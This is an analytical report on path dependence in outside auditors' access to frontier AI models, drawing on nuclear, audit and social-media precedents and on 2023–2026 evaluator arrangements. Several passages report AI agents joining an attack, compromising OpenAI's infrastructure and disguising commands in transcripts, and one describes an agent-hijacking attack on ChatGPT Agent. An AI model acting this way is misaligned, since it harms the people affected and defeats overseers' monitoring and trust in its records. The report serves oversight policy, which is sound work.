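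If access rules work like this, securing access early is much easier than securing it late. But the result depends on payoffs that rise with adoption. If payoffs fall instead, as when growing use of hydroelectric power uses up the best dam sites, an early lead disappears and both options remain in use. Both can also remain in use if the gains from adoption level off.

### Why politics may be stickier than markets

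Pierson argues that political institutions are especially prone to path dependence. They take a lot of resources to set up, people learn to work within them, and each person's best choice depends on what others do. These conditions also exist in markets, but auditors can't switch to a different access law the way customers can switch to a competitor's product.

Politicians also have little reason to act now for benefits that arrive after they leave office. Pierson quotes David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to address the American pension system's long-term shortfall because he did not want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. A legislator asked to fund secure rooms that auditors might need in five years could reason the same way.

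The people who write political rules also often deliberately make them hard to reverse, because they expect their opponents to hold power one day. This could help auditors as well as hurt them. If a strong right of access became law, the same obstacles would protect it from a later government that wanted to weaken it.

Some of Pierson's evidence is less convincing, such as Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for associations open to only one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades. This shows that large organisations last, but they may have lasted because members still found them useful.

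He also accepts that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new system at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. He thinks this is easiest when switching takes little effort and the main difficulty is getting everyone to switch together. A common technical format for reading activations might be such a case, since each developer's main difficulty would be matching what the others use, but a right to see things that companies want to keep secret would not be.

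### What could harden in access to AI models

Access contracts are one kind of rule that might harden. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lived machinery. An access contract becomes such a code when lawyers, security staff and evaluators all know what its clauses allow. A second evaluator can then save months by signing the same text, but also accepts the same limits.

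This effect is probably still weak across the industry. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. That makes it hard for lawyers elsewhere to copy the clauses. The effect could be stronger within a single company, which can offer its last contract as the starting point for the next.

Technical systems could harden too. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which gain more from a track width as more of the railways they connect with use it. If developers offer only an interface for prompts and answers, evaluators will write their software for that interface, and developers will see little demand for another. But Arthur's adopters have to choose between A and B, whereas auditors with access to activations can still send prompts. A shallow interface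 could even make deeper access easier to provide, because the accounts, security checks and contracts built for prompting would serve as a base for it.

Audit staff are the nearest equivalent to the typists in David's account of QWERTY. An organisation that has hired people to write prompts and grade answers will tend to bid for that kind of work. But an experienced engineer could retrain in about two years, so existing skills would slow a change of method without preventing it. Auditors also have more reason to retrain than typists did, if someone will pay for the new skill.

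Company secrecy works differently. It persists because companies control the terms, not because it becomes more useful to auditors or the public as more companies adopt it. Pierson describes how actors with authority can use it to change the rules in their favour, so a small advantage grows. A developer that chooses its evaluators can choose those who accept narrow terms, and their published work then makes those terms look normal. Secrecy seems the most likely of the four to last, and earlier requests would help only if they reduced the companies' control.

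### Lock-in or delay?

Economists still dispute how common harmful lock-in is. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three situations that the literature often treats as one. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when a person keeps parting their hair on the same side. In the second, a choice turns out badly, but nobody could have foreseen it. In the third, a better option was known and feasible, but people failed to take it.

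Only this last situation is evidence that markets fail. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it is rare, because people who can see a better option have a reason to pay for the switch. In the subsidy example above, a company that owned B could pay the first adopter 2 and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis also say that QWERTY is a highly problematic example of a costly mistake.

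There is laboratory evidence against lock-in. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experiments in 2009 and found no case in which market participants stayed with an inferior product. But those participants could switch, while an auditor can't choose to see activations that a developer withholds.

Pierson replies that nobody can patent an institution or raise venture capital to build a better one and collect the gains. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their own claim to private markets, writing that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Access rules mostly fall outside markets, so the objection is weaker for them than for keyboards, but it still puts the burden of proof on those who claim lock-in.

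Access rules are locked in if they become harder to change as more people rely on them, and if they survive even after the people who wanted them stop defending them. A long wait for access doesn't prove lock-in, because someone may only be delaying the change. In that case, the rules stay about as hard to change as they were at the start, and access follows soon after whoever is blocking it gives way. It also helps to compare places that began with different rules, because if they end up with the same access, the starting rules made little difference.

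Three cases in which outsiders waited years for access, and one in which access deepened quickly, allow a rough test.

| Case | Starting point | Deeper access | Years from starting point | Years from the event that reopened the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Model agreement, 1972 | Additional Protocol, May 1997 | 25 | 6, from the discoveries in Iraq |
| Auditors in China | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | Inspections, September 2022 | 20 | 1.8, from the US law threatening delisting |
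| Social media data | Facebook's restrictions, April 2018 | EU access for vetted researchers, October 2025 | 7.5 | 4.9, from the EU's proposal |
| Auditors in the United States | Peer review, 1977 | Inspections by a public board, 2003 | 26 | Under 2, from Enron's bankruptcy |

In every case except social media data, most of the wait came before any event reopened the question. This fits Pierson's account of long stable periods broken by short critical ones. But people identify these events only afterwards, and the table leaves out scandals that changed nothing, so it makes reform after a shock look more dependable than it is.

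### Nuclear inspectors and undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its early agreements covered specified facilities or materials. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the agency adopted a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which covers a country's whole fuel cycle. A 1989 IAEA document describes the new approach as based on verifying material at "certain strategic points".

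Industrial countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Japan, had pressed for limits on inspectors, partly because they feared inspections would expose their commercial secrets. AI companies now raise a similar objection. The drafters still left some room for better methods. For example, Iran's agreement (INFCIRC/214) requires the IAEA to take "full account of technological developments in the field of safeguards".

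Iraq accepted an agreement of the same type. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, people began to ask whether inspectors would have noticed any military use of it. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* recounts that Americans who had recently worked as inspectors said publicly that they could check only what Iraq had declared. The article says this directly conflicted with the agreement, which gives the agency a "right and obligation" to see that safeguards cover all material in all peaceful nuclear activities.

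So some of what hardened was a reading of the rules that was narrower than the rules themselves. This fits Pierson's argument that people in complicated political settings tend to absorb information that confirms their view and filter out the rest. But the text was partly responsible, because it confined routine inspections to agreed points and gave the agency little information about activities elsewhere. The agency could ask for a special inspection only if it had grounds for suspicion, which the routine system was unlikely to provide.

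The problem came to light after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, which allowed the United Nations to impose far more intrusive inspections. These began well. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) reports that Iraqi staff helped the first team measure the declared material and readily showed them the farmland where they had buried highly enriched uranium during the bombing. An inspector who checked only the declared material could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

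In June 1991, the second inspection team found Iraqis removing equipment after the chief inspector had ordered them to leave everything in place. Photographs strengthened the suspicion that the equipment was for enriching uranium. According to the IAEA, the team had concluded by the end of the inspection that Iraq was running an undeclared programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets.

The agency then recovered some parts of its access much faster than others. In February 1992, its board of governors reaffirmed that special inspections could include undeclared sites. This took less than a year because the existing text already allowed it. A year later, the agency used this power to demand access to two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the board could not force it to comply.

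Wider routine access needed new legal authority. The IAEA said in a 1995 report that events in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa had made it "imperative" to update the system. The agency split its reform programme into two parts, the first for measures that existing agreements allowed and the second for those that needed new authority. Money does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since the IAEA expected the new measures to cost no more than the old system after a short initial rise. Negotiations on the second part produced the Additional Protocol of May 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

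The protocol is voluntary, so each country has to accept it. More than 140 have, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not. Iran applied it provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times. If the 1972 agreement had contained the same powers, every country that signed it would have accepted them by signing. To that extent the early text caused a lasting difficulty, because the powers then had to be negotiated separately with more than a hundred countries. But it is doubtful that governments would have signed a stronger agreement in the 1970s, and a treaty that few countries joined might have been worse.

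The Acronym Institute estimates that Iraq might have produced a nuclear weapon in late 1993 if nobody had found its programme. Inspectors had missed the programme for years, and it was a war that stopped Iraq from producing one. Better access would have improved the inspectors' chances of finding the programme, but they would still have needed satellite pictures or other intelligence to know where to look.

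### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors based abroad. The PCAOB had a strong legal right to inspect from the start, but Chinese authorities refused to let its inspectors in, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2009, they formally required auditors to keep their working papers in China and said that foreign regulators should rely mainly on Chinese regulators for on-site inspections.

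European governments also resisted at first, partly because American law did not let the PCAOB share confidential findings with them. Congress changed this in 2010, and the board reached agreements with Britain in January 2011, Germany in 2012 and France in 2013. The drafting fault had helped cause several years of delay in Europe, and agreements followed fairly quickly once it was corrected. The same correction did not give the board access in China, so the original wording can't explain most of the delay there.

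Weak enforcement explains more of it. The PCAOB registered Chinese audit firms before it had inspected them, and let them keep working when it could not inspect them. It kept accepting new firms from countries that blocked its inspections until 2010. By 2022, more than 200 Chinese companies were listed in the United States. Each listing gave more investors, banks and stock exchanges a reason to want to avoid a confrontation. This resembles Arthur's model more closely than anything in the nuclear case does, because the rule became harder to enforce with each new company that relied on weak enforcement.

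The politics changed after a scandal in April 2020, when the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, whose shares traded on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million in sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which banned trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. China agreed to inspections on 26 August 2022, and more than 30 PCAOB staff began work in Hong Kong the following month. In December 2022, the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access.

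China gave way within 20 months of the law, which suggests that it had held out because refusing had few consequences. As more Chinese companies listed in America, American politicians became slower to act, but once they had acted, the listings worked in their favour because Chinese companies had more to lose. An AI regulator might be in a similar position with a company that earns much of its revenue in the regulator's market.

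In its first inspections, the board examined eight audits by the large firms KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In seven of them, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The board called this unacceptable, but said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. The findings suggest that the delay left investors relying for years on audits that were weaker than they looked. Earlier inspections might not have stopped the Luckin fraud, since inspectors review a sample of audits after the event and do not look for fraud themselves.

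### Researchers and social media data

Social media researchers had generous access to platform data before they had any legal right to it. Facebook restricted the data available to outside software in April 2018, after it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained information on up to 87 million users through an academic's app. It offered researchers special datasets instead, but admitted in 2021 that one of them had left out about half of its American users.

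Twitter expanded researchers' access for a while, then cut it back. In January 2021, it began letting approved academics collect up to ten million posts a month for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced that it would end free access, and it later offered large-scale access at prices few universities could pay. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow what spread on Facebook and Instagram, and its replacement was open to far fewer people.

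No early rule hardened in Twitter's case, because there was hardly a rule to begin with. Researchers had written software for Twitter's service and trained students to use it, the kind of investment that David thought had kept QWERTY in place. But typewriter makers adapted to typists because employers wanted machines that their typists could use, whereas Twitter lost little when academics had to abandon their projects. The researchers' investment made them dependent on Twitter but gave the company little reason to preserve their access. AI auditors would be in the same position if they built their methods around access that a developer grants as a favour.

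The EU was already creating a legal right to platform data when Twitter withdrew its service. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and it became law in October 2022. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. One, available since August 2023, lets researchers studying risks to the EU ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts.

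The second route covers data that the public can't see, such as records of how a platform recommends posts. It opened only on 29 October 2025, after the Commission had written the detailed rules. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The regulator in the country where the platform is established then decides whether to issue a formal request. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.

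The regulator has 80 working days to decide, so an application filed on the first day might not have produced a request until late February 2026. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not hold the data or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. If it does, it must propose an alternative. A regulator, not the platform, decides whether the objection is good enough.

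Companies resisted even the easier route. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. In December, it fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine came almost two years after the Commission opened its investigation and more than two years after the duty began.

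In this case, the delay prevented research that nobody can fully carry out later. The European Parliament elections of June 2024 took place after Twitter had ended free access and before vetted researchers could request internal data. Platforms delete posts and change their recommendation systems, so a later study can't recover everything that users saw. AI auditors face a similar loss if a developer retires a model or deletes its training checkpoints before anyone outside has examined them.

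These years of waiting look more like delay than lock-in. There is little sign that the right became harder to win over time, and the EU was able to legislate while the companies were changing their own policies from year to year. The EU's law did take about as long as its right of access to AI models, which suggests that both waits were due in large part to how the EU makes and enforces rules.

### When access deepened quickly

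In under two years, American accountants lost the privilege of checking one another's work. Firms that audited listed companies had done so since 1977, through a peer review system run by their own professional body. Partners knew the system, firms had built procedures around it, and the profession defended it, so on Pierson's account it should have been very hard to remove.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) the following July, and in 2003 the board's staff began limited inspections of the four largest audit firms. The earlier review system had lasted 25 years because the profession wanted it and few voters cared. Once voters did care, Congress could replace it with moderate effort. The old system had also involved reviews, so the firms already kept the files that the new inspectors needed.

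The same law gave the same board a right to inspect Chinese auditors, but the board took 20 years to gain access. Until 2020, Chinese firms could refuse inspection and stay in business, which American firms could not do. This is strong evidence that an access rule's wording matters less than whether someone can enforce it.

Inspectors gained access to Iraq even faster. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, and inspectors were at work there by the middle of May. They could visit sites that Iraq had not declared, which earlier practice had prevented for almost two decades. The IAEA recalls having to send trained teams almost at once without a budget for the task. But Iraq had just lost a war and faced severe sanctions, so its case is weak evidence of how fast a company or an undefeated government would grant access. South Africa is a better guide to what a willing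 party can do. After joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, it let inspectors check its past production in detail, and in 1993 it invited them to examine the weapons programme it had secretly dismantled.

In both countries, the agency could act quickly because it already had inspectors, measuring equipment and links with national laboratories. The American board could recruit from a large accounting profession. Rights of access changed within months, but they were useful so soon because people had already spent decades training for similar work. If a shock led to a right to inspect AI models' internals, the law might change just as fast, but the regulator would find far fewer people to hire.

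## How did outside access to frontier models change between 2023 and 2026?

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the closest AI has come to a shock like Enron's bankruptcy. Within about four months, OpenAI agreed to show outside groups some of its training data, unfinished versions of its models and, for one group, what happens inside them, though no law required it to. The speed of this change suggests that weak access had not yet become an established norm, but the record covers less than four years and mostly concerns two companies.

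### From prompts to written reasoning

Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that every known outside audit of a leading model had been black-box, but there had been few audits by then. The list of assessments in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* starts with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and the next entry, for GPT-4o, is from August 2024. With so few audits, the black-box approach can't have been deeply entrenched. Twelve of the fifteen assessments listed up to September 2026 were partnerships with a developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission.

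For the next two years, evaluators mostly gained earlier rather than deeper access, which gave them more time with the models. In early 2024, Google gave outside groups several weeks of black-box access to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn down its safety filters. That summer, OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI wrote that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release, a practice it traces back to GPT-4.

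Outsiders could still find serious faults this way. In July 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security holes that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

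Rival developers didn't look inside each other's models either. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with some external safeguards switched off (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). A rival could gain commercially from deeper access, so this is weak evidence about what a company would show a non-profit.

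Access became deeper in 2026. Companies usually show customers only a summary of a model's written reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, four developers gave METR access to their models' raw reasoning, a form of grey-box access. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version of the model and updated answers to a questionnaire from the risk report. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

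These changes all came before the break-in, so the black-box norm was already weakening without a shock, though slowly.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI's offices for what they expected to be a two-day visit. They ended up spending six days there, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They returned on 5 August to ask how OpenAI had assembled the data, and again on 15 August, when they received a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI provided these after the researchers showed, in a draft report, exactly what was missing. They could not have identified those gaps from outside the company.

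They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly because there was too much text for three people to read.

In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, though the disguises they saw were all small in scale. An auditor who has only transcripts therefore depends on records that the system under investigation may have altered.

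OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company's plans for preventing a repeat were also out of scope. The seven agreed questions covered matters such as the order of events, how the agents cooperated and why they joined the attack.

The investigators could not query the internal model that was most involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it meant that the investigators could not rerun the model under different conditions or examine its activations, so they had little chance of finding out why it behaved as it did.

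The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published report, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They say that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

A footnote in the report is more troubling than the redactions. The researchers write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their "judgment calls" as they drafted and edited it. They stand by their conclusions, but the footnote is direct evidence that voluntary access can influence a report even when the developer deletes little. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, because the next investigation would not depend on the company's goodwill.

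METR has since said that a full investigation would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes dealt with the causes. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

During the same summer, METR and Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, on stricter publication terms. According to Reuters, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Unlike in the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI and the two non-profits had agreed to two different sets of rules within weeks, which suggests there was no settled norm. The monitoring exercise began on 21 July, eight days after the period covered by the Hugging Face investigation, so the parties had probably been planning it before the attack.

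### Promises and the fight over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised much more. According to Reuters, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access", and the company later endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

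At the end of that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but it doesn't say how evaluators should do their work. Evaluators had meanwhile published their own minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, none of which the Accord requires.

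The companies and the evaluators then argued over who would control the reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

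Terms that can change in three days are not yet fixed. But the companies' concern will probably last, because the facts they most want to protect can be the ones a reader needs to judge a risk. For example, OpenAI removed some figures about the transcripts from the Hugging Face report, citing intellectual property.

The companies also discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder to carry secrets between rivals. It would also limit how many companies outsiders could inspect at once, since so few people can do the work.

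While these talks continued, OpenAI fired three employees, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

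OpenAI said that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (full statement in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak's colleague Mikita Balesni worries that the company will use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The relationship continued, and METR was among the groups OpenAI signed up in November. Outsiders can't tell which account of the firings is right. Either way, METR lost the employee who knew its work best while OpenAI was settling the next round of access.

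### What the four November pilots allow

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. Several of the agreements concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. A dash in the table means press coverage of the agreement gives no figure.

| Assessor | Task | People and time | What it may examine |
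|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, reinforcement learning records |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | — | Model internals, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
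| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts |

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task is to read model internals. Its interpretability researchers will use its software on OpenAI's models to monitor training, trace unwanted behaviour and improve alignment (how well a model does what its developers intend). Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. The company has announced "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems", which could mean every activation in every model or only a few checkpoints from one training run.

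ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Goodfire will therefore work mainly for OpenAI's safety staff, who will use the results to improve the models. This work is valuable and may also produce better tools for auditors, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing. The public has less reason to expect unwelcome findings from Goodfire than from Apollo, which has promised two public reports.

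Apollo has made the fullest case for giving evaluators activations, but it does not seem to have obtained them from OpenAI. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* says OpenAI will provide relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints, but it does not list activations. Yet one of the four claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion. Transcripts can't settle the hardest case for that claim, which is a model that plans without writing anything down.

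Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is hard to check because Apollo can't see what OpenAI withholds. Apollo also wanted the right to share its results with a suitable outside audience even if the developer objected, but did not get it.

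Apollo may suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides. Apollo can follow up on what employees say, but can publish that information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz notes that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

METR has more freedom within a narrower scope, as it will set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for one training run. In October, it had proposed that investigators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the pilot is "less expansive" than the proposal. A second assessment would examine whether OpenAI's monitoring recognises dangerous behaviour, but its scope was still under discussion at the time of the announcement, according to Infobae's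 *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

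Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results on such models. This is a serious gap because the model most involved in the Hugging Face break-in was internal. Under these terms, Transluce could have studied that model and reported its findings to the committee, but not to the public.

### Does this amount to employee-like access?

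The outside groups' access does not fit the plain meaning of Altman's phrase. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, the safety researcher who objected to the lack of Slack access, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to speak to employees. She argues that such conversations show evaluators what they are missing. Korbak wrote that auditors need an employee's level of access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly.

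Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because the groups are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. But he points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the September pledge, which is much harder to satisfy.

OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and says they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. Its reply that embedded evaluation has no standards yet is somewhat persuasive. Nobody has established how many evaluators a company should embed or for how long, and a company that is still fixing its security has reason to start small.

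Still, some standards for outside evaluation exist. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees. It had no more guidance than OpenAI, so a lack of standards does not explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised.

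Anthropic's other arrangement is less advanced. In September, it named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. A month later, Reuters reported that Anthropic had said the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still being worked out. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic may also have the right to approve its reports. METR's position at Anthropic is therefore the strongest known for any outside evaluator at either company, but Anthropic can end it at any time.

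### Has a norm settled?

The depth of outside access has not locked in. Four developers shared raw reasoning with METR about 28 months after the January 2024 survey, and about six months later OpenAI agreed to share training records and, with Goodfire, model internals. Years of prompt-only testing did not make deeper access harder to add, whereas in Arthur's model of lock-in they would have.

Companies seem to have delayed giving access that they were able to give, and gave more of it when refusing began to hurt them. The pressure on OpenAI has not eased since. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced the pilots, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

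This is some evidence against the argument that auditors urgently need to secure access early. Someone who did nothing in 2024 and asked for checkpoints in August 2026 would have found OpenAI more willing than before, but OpenAI might not have invited them. METR and Apollo had already worked with the company on pre-release tests, and the first investigators were on site within about two weeks of the attack. Early work helped these groups by making them known and trusted, though it won them no rights.

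Developers' control over access has changed much less. In the partnerships since 2023, companies have chosen the evaluators, decided what those evaluators could see and usually had a say in what they published. Some publication terms have loosened, but progress has been uneven and each improvement lasts only as long as the contract. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its whole post. In the monitoring exercise that followed, evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions. Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions.

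The case for acting early is stronger here because OpenAI wants its pilots to influence everyone else's. It told NPR that it will share what it learns "to help establish best practices" across the industry. In January 2027, the EU's AI Office will hold its workshop on embedded evaluators, including what access they should have. Transluce's six weeks will end around then, and Apollo may still be working. Officials who want a working example will have OpenAI's contracts and whatever the evaluators can disclose about Anthropic's. A restriction one company wrote for a pilot, such as the ban on publishing results about internal models, could then become part of a general standard.

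For now, the terms differ too much between the four groups to serve as a single template. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. If their agreement lets Transluce publish results on internal models, OpenAI's control over publication is still negotiable, but if OpenAI grants more access and keeps the same publication restrictions, those restrictions may be becoming harder to change.

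## When is early access worth its cost?

Early access costs money for years before it produces reliable answers, and several parties pay for it. Nobody seems to have published the total cost, and some parts of it have no public figures.

| Who pays | What they pay for | Public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Computing that auditors use | One investigation |
| Developers | Secure rooms, software and staff time | None |
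| Developers | Sales lost when a model comes out later | None |
| Auditors and their donors | Salaries and equipment | Overall budgets, but not the cost of reading a model's internals |
| Governments | Testing staff, inspectors and accreditation | Some agency budgets, but not the cost of an inspection |

The only figure for computing costs comes from the Hugging Face investigation. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) treats the $400,000 of free model use as a first estimate of what outside verification costs. That is about $67,000 for each of the six days on site, although serving the requests probably cost OpenAI less than it charges customers. Most of the computing was used to read transcripts, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of studying activations.

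The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that developers need experienced people, who may already be busy, to set up safeguards and oversee evaluators. Standard terms and a single contact person would save some of their time.

Release delays could cost more than everything else. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. If a new model added, hypothetically, $2 billion a year to a company's sales, three more weeks of testing would cost up to $115 million in sales, which is more than METR's donors committed in six months. A developer can avoid much of the delay by giving auditors an earlier version, but the model may change before release, and then the results may no longer apply. Auditors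 who only want to develop their methods can use a model that is already on sale, without delaying a release.

The auditors' main cost is people. A six-person team costs $3.6 million a year, at roughly $600,000 per person including computing, and one team at each of five developers costs $18 million a year. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, expected its grants for better capability evaluations to range from $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years. The largest would fund one team for about 17 months.

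IFP, an American think tank, estimates that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has an operating budget of $15 million. It would need at least $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35A fighter, to do all the work assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI plan, according to IFP. Most of that work does not involve model internals.

How auditors are funded also affects their independence. Anthropic is paying Accenture, but non-profits in its pilots would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, so it could easily afford a few more evaluators. AVERI took no payment for testing Google's model in an enclave. It refuses cash from frontier companies but accepts free use of their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier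 AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested a pooled industry fund, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

Developers bear many of these costs, while the public gets much of the benefit of a good audit. A developer that weighs only its own costs and benefits will therefore give auditors access later than the public would want.

### The value of waiting

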